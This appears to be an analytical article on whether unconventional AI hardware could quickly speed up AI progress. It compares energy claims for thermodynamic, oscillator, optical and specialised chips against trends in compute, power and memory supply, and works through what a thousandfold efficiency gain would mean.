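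Earlier machines of this kind could get stuck. Images of aeroplanes and dogs might both be low-energy states, separated by many high-energy images that look like neither. The chance of climbing a barrier of height ΔE falls as e^(−ΔE), so a barrier of 10 units takes about 22,000 attempts and one of 20 takes about 485 million. The barriers get higher as the model fits the data more accurately. Jelinčič and colleagues instead chain two to eight simple models, each of which removes some of the noise from an image, so none has to cross high barriers.

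Extropic estimates that its chip would match GPU models on black-and-white pictures of clothing while using about one ten-thousandth of the energy. Nobody had built the full chip, so the company simulated it on GPUs and calculated its energy use from a physical model. In the laboratory, it measured only the circuit that makes random bits. Extropic has since used random bits from a test chip in small sampling calculations, and the results were consistent with those from software.

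The saving was much smaller on a harder task, CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32 by 32-pixel colour images in ten categories, such as ships and cats. Jelinčič and colleagues combined their simulated chip with a conventional neural network a tenth of the usual size, and estimated a total energy saving of about tenfold. The conventional network used most of the remaining energy, so making the thermodynamic part more efficient would hardly reduce the total.

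Normal Computing has built working hardware. *Thermodynamic Computing System for AI Applications* (2023) described the first thermodynamic computer whose values vary continuously, a circuit board with eight linked analog cells. The board's successor, the CN101 chip, uses digital circuits. In *AI Inference Needs New Hardware*, Coles (2026), who works at the company, reports that one chip generated handwritten digits and that six chips together generated CIFAR-10 images close to the software result. The six chips needed 62 times fewer cycles when they worked on all the layers at once than when they ran them one after another. This compares two ways of using the same chips, so it doesn't show how they would perform against a GPU. Coles calls the results small-scale.

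### Images from coupled oscillators

When oscillators such as pendulum clocks influence one another, they tend to fall into step. In June 2026 the start-up Unconventional AI released Un-0, a set of image generators based on this effect. Each oscillator i has a phase θ_i, its position in the cycle, which changes according to

dθ_i/dt = ω_i + Σ_j K_ij sin(θ_j − θ_i)

where ω_i is its natural speed and K_ij is the strength of its link with oscillator j. Thousands of oscillators start at random phases. A smaller group, set to represent a category such as "train", pulls them towards a pattern, and a conventional network called a decoder turns the final phases into an image.

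Deutscher (2026), in *Unconventional AI debuts oscillator-based Un-0 model series*, reports that the six models ran as software simulations of between 1,024 and 16,384 oscillators, not on an oscillator chip. The thousandfold energy saving in Live Science's headline, *Startup's 'oscillator-based' AI technology could be 1,000 times more energy efficient*, is the company's goal for future chips. The Next Web described the models' images as comparable to those of leading systems such as Stable Diffusion, but the company said that conventional generators were still better.

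A follow-up, *Conditional Dynamical Systems for Image Generation* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026), gives a better idea of the possible savings. It describes two similar models, one using oscillators and one using voltages that settle towards a low-energy state. In Un-0, choosing a new category means changing links between oscillators, which is slow on a physical chip. The new models keep all the links fixed and change only one bias per oscillator or voltage.

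From detailed circuit simulations, they project that the physical part of the voltage model would use 0.11 microjoules per image. With the decoder on a specialised in-memory chip, the total would be 5.9 microjoules, about 2% of it used by the physical part. With the decoder on a GPU, the total would be in the millijoule range, and conventional computing would use almost all of it. That is still far less energy than most of the GPU generators they tested use.

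### Digital chips built for one job

Designers can also reduce data movement with ordinary digital circuits. Cerebras's wafer-sized processor has 44 gigabytes of memory spread among its 900,000 cores. Cerebras says this memory can transfer a total of 21 million gigabytes a second, about 6,000 times as much as the memory beside an H100. In February 2026 OpenAI released a small coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, that runs on Cerebras hardware at over 1,000 tokens a second.

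Taalas, a Canadian start-up, goes further and builds the weights of one model permanently into a chip, so the chip never has to fetch them from memory. In February 2026 it reported that its first chip ran Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta with eight billion parameters, at about 17,000 tokens a second for one user. An H100 has to read the weights from memory, at about 3.35 trillion bytes a second. If each weight takes two bytes, it must read 16 billion bytes per token, which limits it to about 210 tokens a second for one user.

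Taalas reported this result itself. It stored the weights at three to six bits each, which made the answers somewhat worse. Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, and running a newer model requires a new chip. A GPU produces far more tokens in total when it serves many users at once, so the gap is smaller for a busy data centre than for a single user.

Even so, this seriously weakens the case for unconventional machines. Much of the promised saving comes from keeping weights in one place, and ordinary transistors can do that while running a useful language model exactly as designed. A new kind of computer therefore has to beat these specialised chips as well as GPUs. The table compares the main demonstrations, all of which ran inference on models trained on conventional digital computers.

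| Machine | Task | Model size | Hardware | Compared with | Conversion and memory counted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM analog memory chips | Transcribing speech | 45 million weights | Real | Same network in software | Partly; some steps ran on an ordinary computer |
| Lightmatter's optical processor | Images, text and Atari games | 65,536 weights at a time | Real | Accuracy of 32-bit digital arithmetic | Conversion yes, host computer no |
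| Microsoft's optical computer (Kalinin and colleagues) | Digits and clothing | 256 weights, or 4,096 in turns | Real, with projected energy use | Latest GPUs | Projection covers the analog loop |
| Intel's Loihi 2 | Generating text | 370 million parameters | Real, preliminary | Transformers on a small GPU | Weights stay on the chips |
| Extropic's design (Jelinčič and colleagues) | Black-and-white clothing | Two to eight linked models | Simulated | GPU image generators | Estimated for the whole device |
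| Normal's CN101 (Coles) | Small colour images | Ten-layer network | Real, six chips | Same network in software | No energy comparison |
| Un-0 | Small colour images | Up to 16,384 oscillators | Simulated | Earlier image generators | No energy measurement |
| Voltage model of Sun and colleagues | Small colour images | 9 million parameters | Simulated circuits | GPU image generators | Decoder included |
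| Taalas's chip | Generating text | 8 billion parameters | Real | GPUs and other AI chips | Weights built into the chip |

### Designing models for the machine

Many builders think such comparisons are unfair because of Hooker's hardware lottery. Jelinčič and colleagues therefore design models to suit the physics of their hardware instead of copying Transformers onto it, and think these models might use less energy. Oguz, Yildirim and colleagues (2025), in *Resource-efficient photonic networks for next-generation AI computing*, similarly say that optical systems can be fast and efficient if the algorithms exploit their strengths.

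The image generators offer some evidence for this. Researchers score such models by how closely the statistics of their images match those of real ones, and lower scores are better. With 4,096 oscillators, Un-0 scores 8.86 on CIFAR-10, while Sun and colleagues' oscillator model scores 5.37 with about half as many parameters. When Sun and colleagues removed the oscillators and trained only the decoder, the average score worsened from 5.41 to 10.14. Freezing the links at random values was almost as bad. The trained physical system therefore improves the images, and a design that fits the hardware better can also produce better ones.

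But 5.37 is not a good score by current standards. The paper that made diffusion models popular in 2020 reported a better score, 3.17, on the same images, using slightly different scoring software. Sun and colleagues say they are not yet trying to replace mature GPU models. They tested only three sizes, too few to establish a scaling law. Fully connected systems also become hard to wire as they grow. Their 4,096 oscillators need about 8.4 million links, and a trillion links would require 1.4 million oscillators.

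Language is a bigger gap in the evidence. *Computing with Coupled Oscillator Networks* (2026) explains how oscillators can act as a memory that returns the stored pattern closest to a given input, and extends the idea to attention, the step in which a Transformer weights earlier tokens by relevance. This could be a route to language models, but nobody has shown an oscillator or thermodynamic model that writes text nearly as well as a Transformer of similar cost.

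Some of the builders want their chips to run existing models. Coles argues that customers will not wait for new ones, and criticises designs based on random bits for requiring users to train models to suit the hardware. He compares this with quantum computing, where he thinks researchers built the machine first and then looked for a use. Normal is now working on language models and plans to run them inside memory. Lightmatter also chose to run existing models, and says today's problem is connecting millions of chips. It sells optical links to do this, so light may help AI sooner by carrying data than by calculating with it.

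No analog, optical, spiking or thermodynamic machine has trained a model near the frontier. Oguz and colleagues note that leading models have reached trillions of parameters, over 20,000 times as many as the speech network on IBM's chips. Training is also harder than inference for imprecise hardware because it repeatedly changes the weights by tiny amounts, and a device that can hold only 256 distinct levels cannot store a change of one part in 10,000. Some kinds of analog memory also wear out if the chip rewrites them too often.

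Training in simulation and then copying the weights to the device avoids these problems only if the simulation matches the device. *Model-free optical processors using in situ reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimization* therefore proposes training an optical processor by trial and error on the hardware itself. *120 GOPS Photonic tensor core in thin-film lithium niobate for inference* reports an optical chip that was trained that way to classify 112 by 112-pixel images. The chip does 120 billion operations a second, less than 1/500 the speed of Lightmatter's processor.

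## How quickly a new kind of computer could change AI

A chip that beat GPUs in a laboratory tomorrow would not improve AI straight away. Factories would have to make it in large numbers. Engineers would have to connect it to memory and other chips, and they would need compilers, which translate a model into instructions for a particular machine. Researchers would have to find or adapt methods that suit it, and a developer would have to risk a months-long training run on it before anyone could use the resulting model. Some of these stages can overlap, but a long delay at any one holds up the rest.

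### From a laboratory chip to a trained model

Google's TPU went through these stages unusually fast. Google considered building a chip for neural networks in 2006, but the need became urgent in 2013, when it realised that the growing use of these networks could force it to double its number of data centres. Google Cloud says engineers designed, checked, built and installed the first TPU in 15 months, a job that usually takes several years.

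That chip only ran finished models. Gartenberg's *TPU transformation* (2024) reports that in late 2014, while a factory was making the chip, the team realised that a shortage of training capacity was holding back new models. According to Norrie, Patil and colleagues (2021), Google began using its own training chips in 2017. Outside customers could rent them from early 2018.

| Technology | Starting point | Later milestone | Time taken |
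|---|---|---|---|
| Google's first TPU | Start of design | Running models in data centres, 2015 | 15 months |
| Google's training TPU | Need recognised, late 2014 | Training models, 2017 | 2–3 years |
| Graphics chips for neural networks | CUDA, 2007 | AlexNet, 2012 | 5 years |
| Cerebras's wafer-sized processor | First version, 2019 | OpenAI's first product to run on it, 2026 | 6–7 years |

Google had advantages that a start-up with an optical or thermodynamic chip would lack. TPUs use ordinary digital circuits, so existing factories could make them, and Google was the designer, the programmer and the customer. Even so, while its engineers were working, researchers introduced batch normalization in early 2015, which rescales a network's internal numbers and can greatly shorten training, and the engineers had to add circuits for it to the second chip. Norm Jouppi, who led the work, said it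 was better to give up the last 10–20% of possible optimisation than to build a chip that might be obsolete after a year. Designers are less able to trade optimisation for flexibility in this way when a machine's physics suits only one kind of calculation.

Graphics chips were already on sale in 2007, so the five-year delay before they changed AI came from software, data and methods. Much smaller changes also take years. Epoch AI found that new number formats, which store each value in fewer bits, took three to four years to become widely used.

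A chip can fail before it gets that far, for reasons unrelated to how well it computes. Naveen Rao, an engineer and neuroscientist, founded Nervana in 2014 to make chips for deep learning, and Intel bought it two years later for about $400 million. Intel then bought a competing company and dropped Nervana's chip in 2020, according to the South Korean newspaper Dong-A Ilbo. Rao blames bad decisions by Intel's management.

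### The trend that a new machine must beat

AI developers are already increasing their computing power very quickly. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4-fold to 6-fold. This is slightly faster than the 4.1-fold estimate for notable models of all kinds. Training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year and computing per dollar 1.49-fold, which multiply to 5.2-fold. On these newer figures, the increase in computing per dollar accounts for about a quarter of the growth on a logarithmic scale, rather than a fifth.

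The older estimate of 1.3-fold yearly growth in computing per dollar comes from *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30 % Each Year* (Rahman, 2024). The newer figure covers AI chips sold from 2023 to 2025, and Epoch AI gives it a 90% interval of 1.36-fold to 1.66-fold. Within that period, computing per dollar rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. An ordinary change of chip generation can therefore look like a jump over a year or two.

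These figures use the peak speeds on manufacturers' specification sheets, and they depend on who is buying. In late 2025 Google got about 2.5 times as much peak computing per dollar from its TPU v6e as other companies got from Nvidia's GB300, partly because Google pays its manufacturing partners and avoids Nvidia's profit margin. A company can evidently have a large cost advantage without pulling abruptly ahead in AI.

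A new machine also has to keep its advantage over conventional chips, which continue to improve while its makers get it ready for sale. If conventional chips improved 1.49-fold a year, they would provide 7.3 times as much computing per dollar after five years. A design that began with a tenfold advantage would then be only 1.4 times better, and one that began with a thousandfold advantage would still be 136 times better. The ten-year roadmap by Chen and colleagues also sets a goal of a thousandfold gain, in this case in efficiency. Spread evenly over the decade, that would be a remarkable but gradual improvement, with efficiency doubling every year.

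Developers may not be able to keep raising their spending at the recent rate. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), capital spending by the largest cloud companies has quadrupled since GPT-4's release in March 2023. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* includes a June 2026 projection that five of them would be spending more than their operations bring in by the third quarter. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew about 6-fold in 2023 but has grown 2.5-fold a year since. Training compute can grow faster than the total supply only while developers devote a rising share of their chips to training. If training compute grew only 2.5-fold a year, a thousandfold gain would be worth 7.5 years of growth instead of 4.3.

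### Power and memory

AlexNet's two graphics cards drew about 500 watts at full load, which any household socket can supply. By early 2026 the world's AI data centres had a power capacity comparable to New York State's peak demand of about 31 gigawatts. Ostrovsky (2026) says in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that the power needed to train a leading model has roughly doubled every year and that companies have struggled to get grid connections. A gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build.

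Electricity is still a small part of the cost of AI. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, or about 1,750 watts including cooling, networking and other equipment. At 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, that costs about $1,200 a year, while the chip cost about $26,000 in 2025. If power were unlimited, a chip that used almost none would save its owner only a modest amount. But when a company has a fixed supply of power and must wait years for more, a chip that does ten times as much work per watt lets the same site do ten times as much computing. This efficiency mattered little a decade ago, when most developers could plug in more machines.

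Rao and Ostrovsky disagree about how long the shortage will last. Rao, who now runs Unconventional AI, the start-up behind the oscillator-based image generators, said in April 2026 that raising electricity generation by even 10–20% takes 20 years. Ostrovsky expects supply to keep up with demand, because anyone who can pay for the chips can probably pay for the power. He points out that xAI got a 140-megawatt data centre running in 122 days, partly by using gas turbines. This weakens Rao's argument, since AI companies can build their own generators long before a whole country expands its grid. An efficient chip might therefore arrive after the shortage has eased, when it would be less valuable.

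Memory is also scarce. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025 was advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory closely enough to exchange data quickly. The bottleneck then became high-bandwidth memory, the fast kind mounted beside the processor. Epoch expects this shortage to last through 2027. All three major suppliers have effectively sold out, and some customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines.

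In 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's supply of both advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, but only about 12% of its most advanced processor output. A new kind of computer could avoid the packaging and memory bottlenecks, the two tightest, if it kept a model's weights inside the processor, but not if it replaced only the hardware that does the arithmetic. Processors make up 13–14% of what these designers spend on chip components, compared with 63% for memory, so even a free replacement for the processor would cut component costs by only about a seventh.

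### A thousandfold gain, worked through

Suppose a company announces a chip that does the same calculations as a GPU with a thousandth of the energy. Suppose also that power is the only limit on how much computing developers can do.

1. Convert the gain into years. If it applies to the whole workload, developers can do 1,000 times as much computing. With the logarithm formula for years of progress, that is ln 1000 / ln 5 = 4.3 years of growth in training compute. If the price per calculation also fell a thousandfold, it would equal 26 years of growth in computing per dollar at the older rate of 1.3-fold a year, or 17 years at 1.49-fold.
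2. Allow for the work that the chip leaves unchanged. If it replaces only the part of the workload that uses 60% of the energy, Amdahl's law gives a total gain of 1 / (0.4 + 0.6/1000), or 2.5-fold. That is worth about 0.6 years of growth in training compute.
3. Count how many chips people can install. Suppose the new chips draw 1% as much power as all the AI chips already in use. In the first case they add ten times the existing capacity, which makes the total 11 times as large. In the second they add 2.5%.
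4. Compare this with the usual growth in capacity. In one recent year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. At that rate, an 11-fold increase would normally take two and a half years, and a 2.5% increase takes about nine days.

If 40% of the energy use stays the same, a gain worth years of progress therefore shrinks to one worth days. The chip's share may be even lower than the assumed 60%, because less than half of a data centre's power reaches its AI chips. More efficient chips would need less cooling, but other equipment, such as the network, would still use power.

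Manufacturing enough chips for the third step looks feasible. One per cent of 31 gigawatts is about 0.3 gigawatts, the same as the part of OpenAI's Stargate project that was operating in April 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. That would power about 180,000 new chips if each drew as much as an H100, including supporting equipment. Google expected to build fewer than 10,000 of its first TPU but built over 100,000. It would be harder to meet the first step's condition that the gain applies to nearly all the work.

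Slow adoption would spread the gain over several years. If computing became a thousand times cheaper over five years, it would get four times cheaper each year. With training budgets still growing 3.5-fold a year, training compute would grow about 14-fold a year instead of 5-fold. Developers would notice the change very quickly, even without a jump in any single month.

### From compute to ability

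The weakest step is converting extra compute into ability. The 4.3 years in the example cover only growth in compute, but methods also improve. Estimates of the yearly gain from better methods and data range from 1.57-fold to 16-fold. Combined with 5-fold yearly growth in compute, these estimates make the thousandfold gain equal to 1.6 to 3.4 years of overall progress, and the 2.5-fold gain equal to 2.5 to 5 months.

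The Epoch Capabilities Index has been rising by 14 points a year, so the thousandfold gain might add 22 to 47 points. For comparison, GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, released 13 months apart, differ by 17 points. This calculation, however, treats compute and methods as interchangeable, and they may not be. The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A run a thousand times larger would be well past the size at which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expected chips to become less efficient. But some methods become more valuable as compute grows, so the estimate could also be too low.

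Developers could also use some of the extra compute for experiments. At the three companies for which Ostrovsky gives figures, final training runs took less than a quarter of research and development compute, and most of the rest went to experiments and unreleased models. A sudden surplus would let researchers test many more ideas at full size, though nobody has a reliable way to predict how many good methods that would produce.

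Cheaper inference could spread much faster than cheaper training. A training run needs thousands of chips to work together for months. For inference, a company can run an existing model on a few new machines and send them some of its users' requests. If the machines fail, the company can go back to GPUs the same day.

Conventional systems are also improving quickly at inference. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. The paper attributes about 3-fold of that to better algorithms. A chip that cut the price tenfold would therefore be only 1 to 1.4 years ahead of the trend. Over the same period, the price of running the leading models rose 3-fold to 18-fold a year, because the models got bigger and reasoned for longer. Companies might well spend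 the savings from a new chip on longer reasoning, which would improve their best models without making them cheaper.

Cheap inference would also help with part of training. A reasoning model trained by trial and error has to write a huge number of attempted answers, and writing them is inference. An unconventional machine could produce the attempts while GPUs adjusted the weights. This seems a more likely first use in training than replacing the GPUs altogether.

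### The case for a fast change

One reasonable argument for expecting a jump is that the conditions behind the past delays have changed. In 2007 hardly anyone had a use for a large neural network, but in 2026 demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply, so a company with a better inference chip would have customers waiting. If the chip could run existing models, those customers could also use it without new methods.

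Investors are also ready to fund new hardware. Unconventional AI raised $475 million in December 2025, about three months after it was founded, at a valuation of $4.5 billion. By Hooker's estimate of $30–80 million per chip, that would pay for six to sixteen designs. Production can also grow quickly once a design is established. The total computing power of the TPUs shipped by Broadcom, which helps Google make them, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to the equivalent of two million H100s. But that growth depended on a supply chain that Google had spent a decade building.

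The newest argument is that AI could shorten the work of developing a new kind of computer. Programmers normally divide a computer system into layers, such as a compiler and a library of standard operations, so that people can manage its complexity, but these layers make it somewhat less efficient. Rao argues that AI can increasingly write all of the software, so a new machine may no longer need the same layers. Chen and colleagues also want AI involved at every stage of chip design, because AI methods change within months while hardware takes years to develop.

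Companies have so far reported modest gains from AI-assisted chip design. In 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit for a forthcoming TPU, and the chip's designers confirmed the change was correct. Conventional design software independently found the same saving later in the design process. In October of that year, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company's models had made parts of its first chip smaller and shortened the schedule. He gave no overall figures, and added that human experts could have found the same improvements with more time.

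The evidence for software is stronger. AlphaEvolve made a calculation used in training Google's Gemini models 23% faster on average, which cut total training time by 1%. Work of this kind took engineers days instead of months. Yuksekgonul and colleagues' system also sped up code for graphics chips. These results support Rao's point about software more than hopes of inventing better hardware, because both systems improved programs for well-understood chips and could test those programs automatically.

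AI also cannot do much to shorten the time factories need. Suppose a chip takes 18 months to design and 12 months to manufacture, test and install. If AI made design ten times faster, the total would fall from 30 months to about 14, and even faster design could save less than two more months. Mistakes cause long delays because each new version has to go through the factory again. Rao expects fast conventional arithmetic to remain important for some time, and thinks his company's machines will first take over work that existing chips do poorly.

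### Signs of a hardware-led jump

The measurements in this table would show whether a jump was becoming more likely. The thresholds are judgements based on the figures above, and a machine would have to pass several of them.

| Measure | More likely | Less likely |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per token for a language model with at least 100 billion parameters, tested independently on a complete system | A tenth or less of what the best GPU system uses | Still more than half at the end of 2028 |
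| Share of the original workload's energy that the new machine replaces | 95% or more, which allows gains of up to 20-fold | 60% or less, which limits the gain to 2.5-fold |
| Power drawn by the new machines shipped in one year | 1% of the power of all AI chips in use | Under 0.01% five years after the first sale |
| Time an outside team needs to get a current model running at full accuracy | Under three months | Over three years |
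| Largest training run on the new machine that matches a GPU run's accuracy | 10^26 FLOP | Under 10^23 FLOP five years after the first sale |
| Yearly growth in average computing per dollar, now 1.49-fold | 4-fold or more | 1.66-fold or less |
| Time to build a gigawatt data centre, now about two years | Over three years, which makes efficient chips more valuable | Under one year |
| Yearly rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, now 14 points | 28 points or more after developers adopt the machine | 14 points or less despite ten times the compute |

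The energy test would probably come first, since a company can run it on a few machines before mass-producing them. But outsiders may learn of it late. Google, for example, was using its first TPU in 2015 but did not reveal it until 2016. Large-scale production is harder to hide, because the leading designers already buy nearly all the advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory that factories can make, and a large new buyer would leave them short.
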